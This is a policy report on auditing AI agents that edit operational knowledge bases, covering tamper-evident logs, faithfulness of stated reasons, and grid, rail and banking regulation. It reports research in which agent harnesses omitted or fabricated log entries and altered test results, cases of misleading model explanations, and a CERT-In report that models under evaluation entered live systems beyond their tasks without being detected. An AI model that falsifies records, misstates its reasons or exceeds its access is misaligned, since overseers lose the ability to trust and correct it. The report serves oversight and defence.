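The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* suggests a "Day Without Internet" drill for infrastructure operators with few cybersecurity resources, in which staff practise running the service manually. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends making the ability to keep operating a central aim of US policy on AI security, though it focuses mainly on attackers who use AI. Both are recommendations and give no evidence of how well staff would cope.

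A drill for wrong entries could use the line A case. Organisers would plant the 460 MW limit in a copy of the knowledge base, let the software make 72 plans from it, and then withdraw the agents. They would time how long staff took to produce a safe plan for the next hour, and count how many of the 72 plans staff found, as well as how many of the outages and route limits derived from the same entry. If staff took more than an hour to produce the safe plan, the operator would need more trained people or a simpler fallback before giving agents more authority.

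## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

Staff can recheck the 72 plans built on line A's false limit only if they have a record of which plans used it. That record belongs in the audit trail, a lasting, ordered account of changes and decisions that people can use to reconstruct events. It should show investigators what changed, who or what changed it, on what evidence, under whose authority, what the agent could see at the time, and which decisions followed.

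### The record of one edit

Here is an invented record of the edit to line A. The last column matters because each field is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it.

| Question | Field | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Entry and values | Line A's limit, from 400 MW (version 6) to 460 MW (version 7) | Database |
| | Times | Stored Monday 09:00; said to hold from Sunday 16:00 | Database; agent |
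| Who or what changed it? | Account | Ratings agent 1 | Login server |
| | Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | Software that runs the agent |
| On what evidence? | Source | Repair note 771, filed by crew 6 on Monday at 08:40 | Document store |
| | Passage | "Work on the line complete. Rated 460 MW." | Document store |
| | Stated reason | "Crew reports a new rating for line A" | Agent |
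| Under whose authority? | Permission | Standing permission to edit ratings, granted by the head of outage planning | Authorisation server |
| | Approval of this edit | None | Authorisation server |
| | Checks | Format and range passed, under version 12 of the rules | Checking software |
| What could the agent see? | Retrieved items | Note 771; line A's entry, version 6 | Retrieval software |
| Which decisions followed? | Later uses | 72 hourly plans, one route limit, one maintenance outage | Each program or person that used the entry |

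"None" in the approval field records that nobody approved the edit, whereas a blank may mean that the record is missing. If the authorisation server loses its log for an hour, nobody can tell whether an engineer approved an edit made in that hour. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore allows three verdicts on a claim such as "an engineer approves every rating change": the records support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One unapproved change contradicts the claim if the approval log is complete, but supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every change.

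A log can record many events and still lack the one field needed to check a rule, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents*. If a log records "rating updated" but not the old and new values, an auditor cannot tell whether the edit broke a 5% cap on changes. Zhao found this kind of gap in a draft internet standard for agents. The standard's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

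Zhao also distinguishes a click from an authorisation. In a hypothetical case, a firm's agent emails a document after someone presses "confirm" in its chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The agent's own interface recorded the confirmation, so the record shows only that the interface logged a click under someone's account. An approval for line A should likewise be stored in a system the agent cannot write to.

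The source fields show where the entry came from. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* recommends that people be able to trace a stored item to the task, user, agent, model or policy that produced it. Tracing a derived entry takes more than one link. The record for the route limit should point to version 7 of line A's entry, and that version's record should point to note 771, so that an engineer who doubts the route limit can find the crew's note.

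### Reconstructing what the agent saw

An investigator who opens the knowledge base on Thursday sees Thursday's entries, which may differ from what the agent read on Monday. Sharma and Shah, in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose logging enough to rebuild the earlier view. For line A, the work would go as follows:

1. Take the list of items that the software retrieved, with their version numbers.
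2. Fetch those exact versions from the version history.
3. Find any summaries the agent received, along with their sources and the version of the program that wrote them.
4. Reapply the filters that removed or shortened material, and add the agent's instructions.

It is safer to store each summary than to regenerate it, since the wording may change.

The list should contain what entered the prompt, not everything the agent could have looked up. Vispute and Kadam (2026), engineers at Oracle, make this distinction in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. Their example record, from an agent that diagnoses database faults, gives the identifiers of the three passages the agent retrieved. The list in the line A record has no entry for line B, which suggests a fault in retrieval as well as in the agent's reading of the note. These faults need different repairs.

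Sharma and Shah claim only that staff could reconstruct the context and rerun the rule checks, provided the log captured everything that affected them. Rebuilding the prompt does not guarantee that the model would give the same answer again.

The record also needs two times for each value: when it held in the world and when the database stored it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. After Thursday's correction, line A's history would look like this:

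| Limit | Said to hold from | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2021 |
| 460 MW | Sunday 16:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| 400 MW (correction) | Sunday 16:00 | Thursday 09:00 |

An investigator can now look up both the limit for Tuesday at noon according to the best current knowledge, which is 400 MW, and the limit the database gave on Tuesday, which was 460 MW. With only the first figure, the scheduling software would seem to have failed to apply the limit, when in fact it had received the wrong one.

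### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Someone who wanted to hide a mistake could alter the log afterwards. A hash function, H, makes such changes visible. It turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Suppose record 2 gives line A's new limit as 460 MW, and someone changes it to 400. The fingerprint h(2) no longer matches the record. Because h(3) depends on h(2), and h(4) on h(3), every later fingerprint fails to match too.

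Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from record 2 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, notes that a complete rewrite can be detected only with a copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere. The company could send that copy to its auditor every hour. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company keeps both the log and the copy, an outsider still has to trust the company.

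Checking a chain means working through it record by record. A Merkle tree makes it quicker to prove that a particular record is in the log. Software hashes each record, then repeathedly hashes the results in pairs until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. Each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, so 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records take 20 rounds.

To prove that the edit to line A is in the log, the company hands over that record and 20 hashes, one from each round. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes, and the auditor never sees the other records. At 200 edits a day, such a tree would cover more than 14 years. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), public logs already use this method to protect billions of the certificates that identify websites.

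*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested hash chains and Merkle roots by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions. The hash chain exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last record because no later hash depended on it. Adding a Merkle root for every 100 records exposed those changes too.

Neither method caught a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Publishing each root on a public blockchain exposed all ten forks. A timestamping service or a shared public log could serve the same purpose if everyone agreed in advance to trust it, but Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test either.

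### Records that are false or incomplete from the start

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a record after it is written, but they do not prove that it was true or complete when it was written. The mistaken edit to line A would pass all these checks, because the log accurately records that the agent stored 460 MW.

The software that runs an agent usually also writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one such program, which runs coding agents, omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The program's hash chain still verified all 28 logs.

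Gaps also appeared without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the program rejected them and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. These and similar rejections left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

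Careful reading is a poor substitute for that second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to judge the originals and the altered copies separately. The AI model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals as altered. The majority verdict of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

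A second log, written outside the agent's software, did much better. It recorded the messages to and from the model, the processes the agent started and the files it changed. Software then compared the two logs and looked for items that appeared in only one. With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An attacker who knew the rules could still get a fabrication through by repeating a genuine sentence. Dai and colleagues fixed this by changing the comparison so that each sentence counted only once.

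The second log has to cover actions as well as messages. In another test, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message log, so both received the false result. The separate record of processes still contained the failure, and revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

These were short programming tasks, but the method is easy to apply to a knowledge base. A database run by another team can keep its own list of edits. Comparing that list with the agent's log shows which edits the agent left out and which it recorded but never made. Such a comparison can catch errors like one described by Vispute and Kadam, in which an agent reported searching a data-centre region in Montreal when its request went to Ashburn. Few companies will get this by default. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a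 log an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

### How far to believe an agent's stated reason

The stated reason is the least reliable field in line A's record. The agent may have chosen line A because the software retrieved no other line's entry, then written "Crew reports a new rating for line A" as the reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the output.

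A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor prefers answer B, and checks whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they used it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later study of 12 openly available models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on their training than on their size.

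Explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict what the model will decide in a similar case. The study used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in age. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. If an observer was right 80% of the time without the explanation, eliminating 25% of the errors would raise that to 85%.

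But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of steering it into four women, and gave the reason that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. The leading models' explanations were misleading about 6–9% of the time. At that rate, a log of 200 edits a day would include 12 to 18 misleading explanations, although answering a yes-or-no question about a patient is very different from editing a line rating.

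Another model's explanation of the edit may be more convincing without being more accurate. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three models had to explain another agent's demonstrably wrong actions. They justified the action in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases, for instance as a way to smooth demand. The sample is small and at least two of the models are old, but a grid engineer could easily accept that sort of explanation.

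A better way to test a stated reason is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code that generated random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had misled it. Each such investigation cost about $1–2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI investigator predict which changes to the input would change the output.

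Staff could do the same for line A by running the agent, for example, 30 times on the reconstructed prompt and 30 times with line B's entry added. If it chose line A in 27 of the first 30 runs and two of the second 30, the missing entry was a major cause of the error, whatever reason the agent had given. This works only while the same version of the model is available, so the operator should run the test soon after finding the error.

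Designers disagree about whether to log an agent's reasons. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and contracts sometimes forbid logging it. Vispute and Kadam have the agent record what it intended, observed and concluded at each step, and compare this to a doctor's case notes. Explanations have some predictive value, so one short reason is worth keeping if it is labelled as the agent's own account and never counted as evidence that the edit was right.

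### Private data, volume and cost

A log detailed enough for reconstructing everything an agent saw will also contain a great deal that outsiders should not see. A bank's log would contain customers' names and payments. From a grid operator's log, an attacker could learn which lines are out of service and how close the others are to their limits.

Encryption can limit which events each auditor can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read all of it.

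Every record in the chain must stay unchanged, but private data can still be deleted if the chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, as in *aiAuthZ*. There, software erases the encrypted text after a set period and leaves the fingerprints, so the chain still verifies. Fingerprints of short, predictable values need extra protection. For example, someone could find a line's rating by hashing every whole number up to 2,000 and looking for a match. Adding a random string to each value before hashing it prevents this, provided the software later erases the string as well. The evidence behind an entry should be kept for as long as the entry's old values are.

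Keeping an audit trail requires few computing resources. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, logging and sealing an event typically took 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes, though the slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each action against a policy before writing a signed record, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. By comparison, a language model usually takes at least a second to respond.

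Publishing one root per 100 events on a low-cost blockchain cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. On that schedule, an operator with 200 edits a day would publish only twice a day, and up to half a day's records could be rewritten without detection. Publishing every hour instead would cost about $20 a year at the same price per root.

Storing what the agent saw takes much more space than storing fingerprints. Vispute and Kadam estimate 25–130 KB for a ten-step investigation, based on a stylised example rather than measurements. At 130 KB each, 200 edits a day would fill about 9.5 GB a year, which is still cheap to store. Dai and colleagues' second log took 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly because two of the programs rewrote their entire log at every step.

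People's time is the scarcer resource. Knight's staff failed to act on 97 emails, and an agent's log can gain far more entries than that in an hour. Separate fields make a log easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the incident themselves, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

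Software can also run such searches continuously. A standing search for "line limits raised without an engineer's approval" would have listed line A's edit on Monday morning, three days before an engineer noticed it.

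## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Searching for limits raised without approval helps only if someone has decided that raising a limit requires approval. Sometimes the law specifies this, but more often the company has to decide. Officials wrote most of the relevant rules with software releases, statistical models or new equipment in mind, so it is often unclear whether they cover an agent's edit to one line of stored text.

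The rules also differ in how binding they are. A law binds the companies it covers. A technical standard usually binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, although the reliability standards for the North American grid are mandatory. Guidance is advisory. One example is the blueprint that India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In (2026), published in May. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, also published principles in December 2025 for using AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. Agencies from five other countries co-wrote the principles.

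| Rule | Sector | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Several | Law, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or later |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banking | Law, applied since January 2025 |
| EU common safety method for risk assessment | Rail | Law |
| NERC CIP-010 | Power | Mandatory standard |
| EN 50716 | Rail | Technical standard for software |
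| US and UK model-risk guidance | Banking | Supervisors' guidance |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC's principles | Operational technology | Voluntary guidance |
| CERT-In's blueprint | All, in India | Voluntary guidance |

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

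The Act treats the three sectors differently:

| Agent's work | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Power: managing electricity supply | High-risk if the agent is a "safety component" |
| Rail: signalling or train control | The main duties don't apply directly, but the EU must take them into account when it writes rail rules |
| Bank: scoring people's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Bank: detecting fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category |

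An agent that changes the minimum income for a loan could therefore face much stricter rules than one that changes a fraud threshold, even if both edit the same database.

Whether a power company's AI is high-risk depends mostly on whether it counts as a safety component. Cooley explains that AI which only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would pose no risk to health or safety. A tool that summarises maintenance requests might be excluded on this basis. An agent that can raise line A's limit is less likely to be, because a limit set too high can let the line overheat and sag.

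If the EU AI Act classes an agent as high-risk, its supplier must design it to log events automatically, including those that help identify risks. The company using it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, who must be able to override or stop the system and be aware of automation bias. But the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each edit, so a company could comply and still let an agent change ratings by itself.

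### When an edit changes the AI system itself

The supplier of a high-risk system must repeat its compliance assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Raising line A's limit from 400 to 460 MW probably doesn't meet that definition, because it changes the data that the agent and other programs use but not how the agent works. The answer is less clear if the agent rewrites its own procedure, for example by deleting the step in which it asks a crew which line they repaired. Stored text can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new software release can, as it did with Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

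For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act doesn't treat a change as a substantial modification if the supplier determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's introductory text describes such learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out, which seems to fit an agent that edits its own procedures. Suppliers of these systems must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

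Nobody can list in advance every sentence an agent might write, so a supplier could instead describe boundaries, such as "the agent may add examples to its procedure but may not remove a check". It is uncertain whether assessors will accept such boundaries, because the duties haven't taken effect yet. If a power company's own edits go beyond what the supplier planned and count as a substantial modification, the company takes on the supplier's legal duties.

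Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Cooley. A power company could argue that its agent's design has not changed since 2027, even though the agent has rewritten most of its own runbook since then.

### Banking: raising a fraud threshold

Suppose an agent at an EU bank raises the threshold for holding first payments from $5,000 to $50,000. DORA requires banks to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information and communication systems, explicitly including changes to software and "security parameters".

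If the threshold is a setting in the program that screens payments, changing it is almost certainly a regulated change. But the threshold might be a sentence in a fraud manual, such as "Hold any first payment above $5,000." Editing that sentence looks like a policy change when only people read the manual, but once an agent uses the manual to decide which payments to hold, the sentence does the same job as the software setting. DORA doesn't directly address this case. A cautious bank would treat both edits as system changes because they have the same effect on customers.

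More detailed EU rules under DORA require banks to keep the function that approves a change independent of the functions that request and implement it. The agent's edit breaks this rule if the agent requested, approved and implemented the new threshold. The rules don't explicitly require a human to approve each change, so a bank might try to use a second agent as the approver, but two agents built on the same model could easily make the same mistake. Either way, the bank's management body has ultimate responsibility for the risk.

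The bank must also plan how to reverse a failed change, keep logs of its change management, and protect those logs from tampering. In an emergency, it can make a change first, then document, assess and approve it. This would help with a sudden fraud, provided the bank doesn't treat every edit as an emergency.

Because DORA's controls depend on risk, a bank could reasonably approve a narrow class of edits in advance, such as adding a card that a customer has reported stolen. Approving in advance whatever threshold the agent might choose would be much harder to justify.

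US and UK model-risk guidance has limited relevance because it concerns quantitative models, such as a program that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. In April 2026 US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A fixed threshold is not by itself a model. If the bank used a statistical model to choose the $50,000 threshold, the guidance could apply to that model but not to the agent that stored the threshold.

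The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has principles, in effect since May 2024, for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should consider applying model controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if the rules aren't models. Hundreds of fraud rules that affect one another could count as complex, though a single threshold hardly would. These banks therefore have a reason to review an agent's edits together as well as one by one.

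Regulators are still considering what rules agents require. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, an October 2026 paper on cyber resilience, is explicitly not regulatory guidance and creates no requirements. It usefully distinguishes between controlling which actions an agent may take and controlling whether the results are what was intended. An agent allowed to edit thresholds stays within its permissions when it sets one to $50,000, but the bank did not intend to release the payments that follow.

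### Rail: deleting a speed restriction

The EU's common safety method for rail, in Regulation 402/2013, applies to technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway, so it includes some changes to written procedures that a rule about software would not cover. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

The company proposing a change first decides whether it affects safety. If so, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is "significant". Suppose an agent deletes the 30 km/h limit at a level crossing. The result depends on whether the company assesses that deletion or its earlier decision to let an agent delete restrictions at all:

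| Criterion | Deleting one restriction | Letting an agent delete restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible result of a failure | A train hits someone at that crossing | The same, at any crossing the agent can edit |
| Novelty | Low, because staff remove restrictions routinely | High |
| Complexity | Low | High |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Low, if staff check what trains receive | Higher, because the agent may make many edits |
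| Difficulty of going back | Low, before the next train | Low, if people can still do the work |
| Recent smaller changes taken together | Other restrictions recently removed | Other tasks recently given to agents |

A railway would probably treat the deletion as routine work under an existing procedure, even though the worst case is severe. Giving the agent permission looks much more like a significant change, which would require a full risk assessment, a record of hazards and a report from an independent assessment body. The company proposing the change must also declare in writing that it has controlled the risks. If it decides that the change isn't significant, it must document why.

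This approach avoids a formal safety assessment for every speed restriction, but it relies heavily on the original assessment. If that assessment assumed that the agent would delete a restriction only after an engineer signed off, an edit that removed the sign-off step would be an operational change. The railway should assess that edit, even though it changes only one sentence and no software.

The last criterion protects against gradual expansion. A railway might let an agent write fault logs, then suggest repairs, then add restrictions, then delete them. Each step might seem minor compared with the one before, so the company must consider recent changes together. A cap on the total change to a power line's rating since its last approval follows the same principle.

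EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657. It sets requirements for developing, testing and maintaining software according to how much safety depends on it. It also covers application data, which adapts a general program to a particular railway. For example, a signalling program might need the positions of points and signals at one station.

A permanent speed limit built into that data would easily fall within the standard. A temporary restriction that staff enter on Monday and remove on Friday looks more like an operating input than a new version of the software, although the train's computer enforces both. The limits that disappeared on the Cambrian lines were temporary. The standard can help ensure that the program handles a restriction correctly, but the railway still needs a separate rule on who may remove one.

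### Power: raising line A's limit

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the North American grid. These standards become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. CIP-010, which covers configuration changes, seems the obvious standard to apply when an agent edits a knowledge base.

CIP-010-4, which has applied since October 2022, requires a company to record a baseline for its more important control systems. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, purchased or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline, update the baseline within 30 days, and check that the change hasn't weakened its security controls. For the most critical systems, it must also test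 changes beforehand and look for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days.

Line A's limit isn't on that list. An engineer who installed a new version of the agent on a covered system would need authorisation, but the agent could then raise the limit to 460 MW without departing from the baseline. The 35-day check wouldn't find the false limit either, because the software would still be the version the company had approved. CIP-010's treatment of the agent's stored instructions is less certain, because a company could regard them as part of its custom software or as data that the software reads.

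NERC's FAC-008 covers the rating itself. It requires line owners to document a method for rating their lines and to set ratings that follow it. A limit of 460 MW based on a note about line B wouldn't follow the owner's method, whether a person or an agent entered it. FAC-008 makes the owner responsible for a correct rating, but it doesn't require approval of each edit. If the owner's rating is still 400 MW and only the grid operator's copy is wrong, the owner may have complied fully.

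FERC's Order 881 also requires US transmission providers to keep a database of which line ratings were in effect, and when, over at least the previous five years, although FERC gave several grid operators extra time to comply. Such a database would show that the limit rose from 400 to 460 MW on Monday, but not necessarily that an agent made the edit or which repair note it had read.

NERC's CIP-004 standard requires training and background checks for people with electronic access to important systems. An AI agent can't have a criminal-record check, and training staff to use it doesn't test the agent itself. The company can check the engineer who manages the agent's account, but that engineer may never see most of the agent's edits.

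A 2024 NERC white paper covers AI in real-time grid operations but imposes no requirements. Under the current rules, the edit to line A could make the operator's grid less safe without breaching CIP-010.

### Government guidance on operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and falling back on conventional automation or manual operation when AI fails. They also say that people remain responsible for physical safety.

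Operators can put recommendations from AI that only advises through their existing change process. Where AI updates the logic that controls equipment, the agencies recommend points at which a person can intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. For line A, this supports having the agent propose 460 MW and an engineer decide whether to use that figure.

The guidance fits less well if the agent edits the limit directly. This doesn't look like active control, since the agent hasn't sent a command to any equipment, but it is more than a recommendation because the scheduling software now accepts plans it would have rejected. The agencies expect language models to work mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the control network. That separation protects the equipment from direct commands, but it gives less protection if tomorrow's schedule depends on a limit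 stored on the business network.

The logging advice for either arrangement is that operators should record the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and give the AI an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If the agent uses an engineer's account, the log will wrongly show that an engineer raised the limit.

Operators can also write some of the guidance into supplier contracts. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice and to let operators disable AI features. Without the right to disable these features, a railway or power company that buys an agent inside a larger product may be unable to switch off the agent's editing function.

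More recent guidance deals specifically with agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC issued jointly with other agencies, covers risks from excessive privileges, poor configuration and unclear accountability. It is intended for critical infrastructure as well as government and industry, and it too is voluntary.

### India's guidance in 2026

CERT-In's May blueprint recommends that organisations define what AI agents may do, monitor and log them continuously, and be able to override them or shut them down. Organisations should also "restrict fully autonomous critical actions" and maintain a way to approve AI-assisted decisions. Raising a line limit or deleting a speed restriction seems critical in the ordinary sense, but the blueprint doesn't define which actions are critical. The recommendation also concerns actions, so a company could overlook a knowledge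 base edit that leads to a critical action only later.

*CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, describes the blueprint as non-binding but recommends treating it as a sign of what regulators will expect.

On 4 November CERT-In issued separate guidelines on auditing AI. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), companies must classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on how severe an incident would be, how independently the AI decides, what data is involved and whether anyone could recover it. An agent that can raise line limits by itself would probably rank near the top, above one that drafts fault logs for a dispatcher to check.

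Companies must also be able to trace and independently verify training data, configurations, prompts and system changes. This requirement comes closer to covering stored text than CIP-010 does, because an agent's instructions and the knowledge base entries it retrieves become part of its prompt. But an edit to the knowledge base might go unrecorded if a company logs only changes to its standard prompt.

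The legal force of the November guidelines is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that they give no legal basis, start date or consequence for ignoring them. Yet they don't exempt small companies with high-risk or critical systems. Two of their requirements have a firmer basis, because binding directions from 2022 already require organisations in India to report listed cyber incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days.

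An agent's accidental error may not count as a cyber incident. If it did, an Indian grid operator that noticed line A's false limit at 09:00 on Thursday would have to report it by 15:00. By then, staff might have replaced the next few hourly plans but not traced the other decisions that used the limit.

### How long companies must keep records

An error in a line rating can stay hidden for months, so the minimum period for keeping records matters as much as what they contain. The periods vary widely:

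| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Security logs for important North American grid systems, under NERC's CIP-007 | 90 days |
| System logs in India | 180 days |
| Logs of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Six months, once the duties start |
| Evidence of compliance with CIP-010 | Three years |
| Past line ratings under FERC's Order 881 | Five years |
| Change logs under DORA | The bank decides, according to risk |

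Suppose line B fails eight months after the agent's edit. A US operator would still have to have the history of line A's rating, but it could lawfully have deleted the security log showing which account made the change. If no other rule or policy had required the operator to keep the agent's prompt, investigators would know when the rating changed but not why.

### Arguments for and against new rules

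Gaps that regulators acknowledge are part of the case for new rules. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing, not operational technology. They add that AI may not meet strict safety standards and that its decisions can be hard to trace in an audit. CERT-In argued in November that conventional cybersecurity controls and ethical principles aren't enough on their own.

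AI developers told CERT-In that their models, while being evaluated, had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, according to an October notice in the agency's *Advisories*. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, and none of the affected organisations had detected them.

This evidence also supports the opposite argument. According to CERT-In, the weaknesses behind the incidents were conventional, such as exposed credentials, so enforcing existing security rules might have kept the agents out. The reported cases involved reading records rather than changing operating rules, so they don't show how well existing change controls would handle an agent's edits.

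The Dubai Financial Services Authority considers existing cybersecurity and resilience frameworks still relevant, but asks whether AI has changed the risks enough that the frameworks need adapting. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this "wait and see" approach.

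Companies' main objections in Europe have been about timing and duplication. Cooley reports that industry and member states worried about having to comply before the technical standards existed. The EU responded with the delay. It also removed a requirement that some machinery satisfy both the AI Act and the separate machinery law. Banks could reasonably make the same objection about duplication if agents needed a new approval process on top of DORA's.

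A narrower reform would clarify what counts as a change under existing rules. FERC and NERC could extend configuration control to any stored value or instruction that can alter what a control room accepts as safe. EU financial regulators could confirm that DORA covers a written fraud rule once software acts on it. These steps would not require a new law for agents and would apply equally to edits by people.

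The definition would need a threshold so that routine corrections to logs don't become regulated changes. The common safety method is a workable model because companies first judge whether a change is significant for safety, and must do a full assessment only if it is. Regulators would still have to check these judgments, since a company that wants faster edits has a reason to call its changes insignificant.
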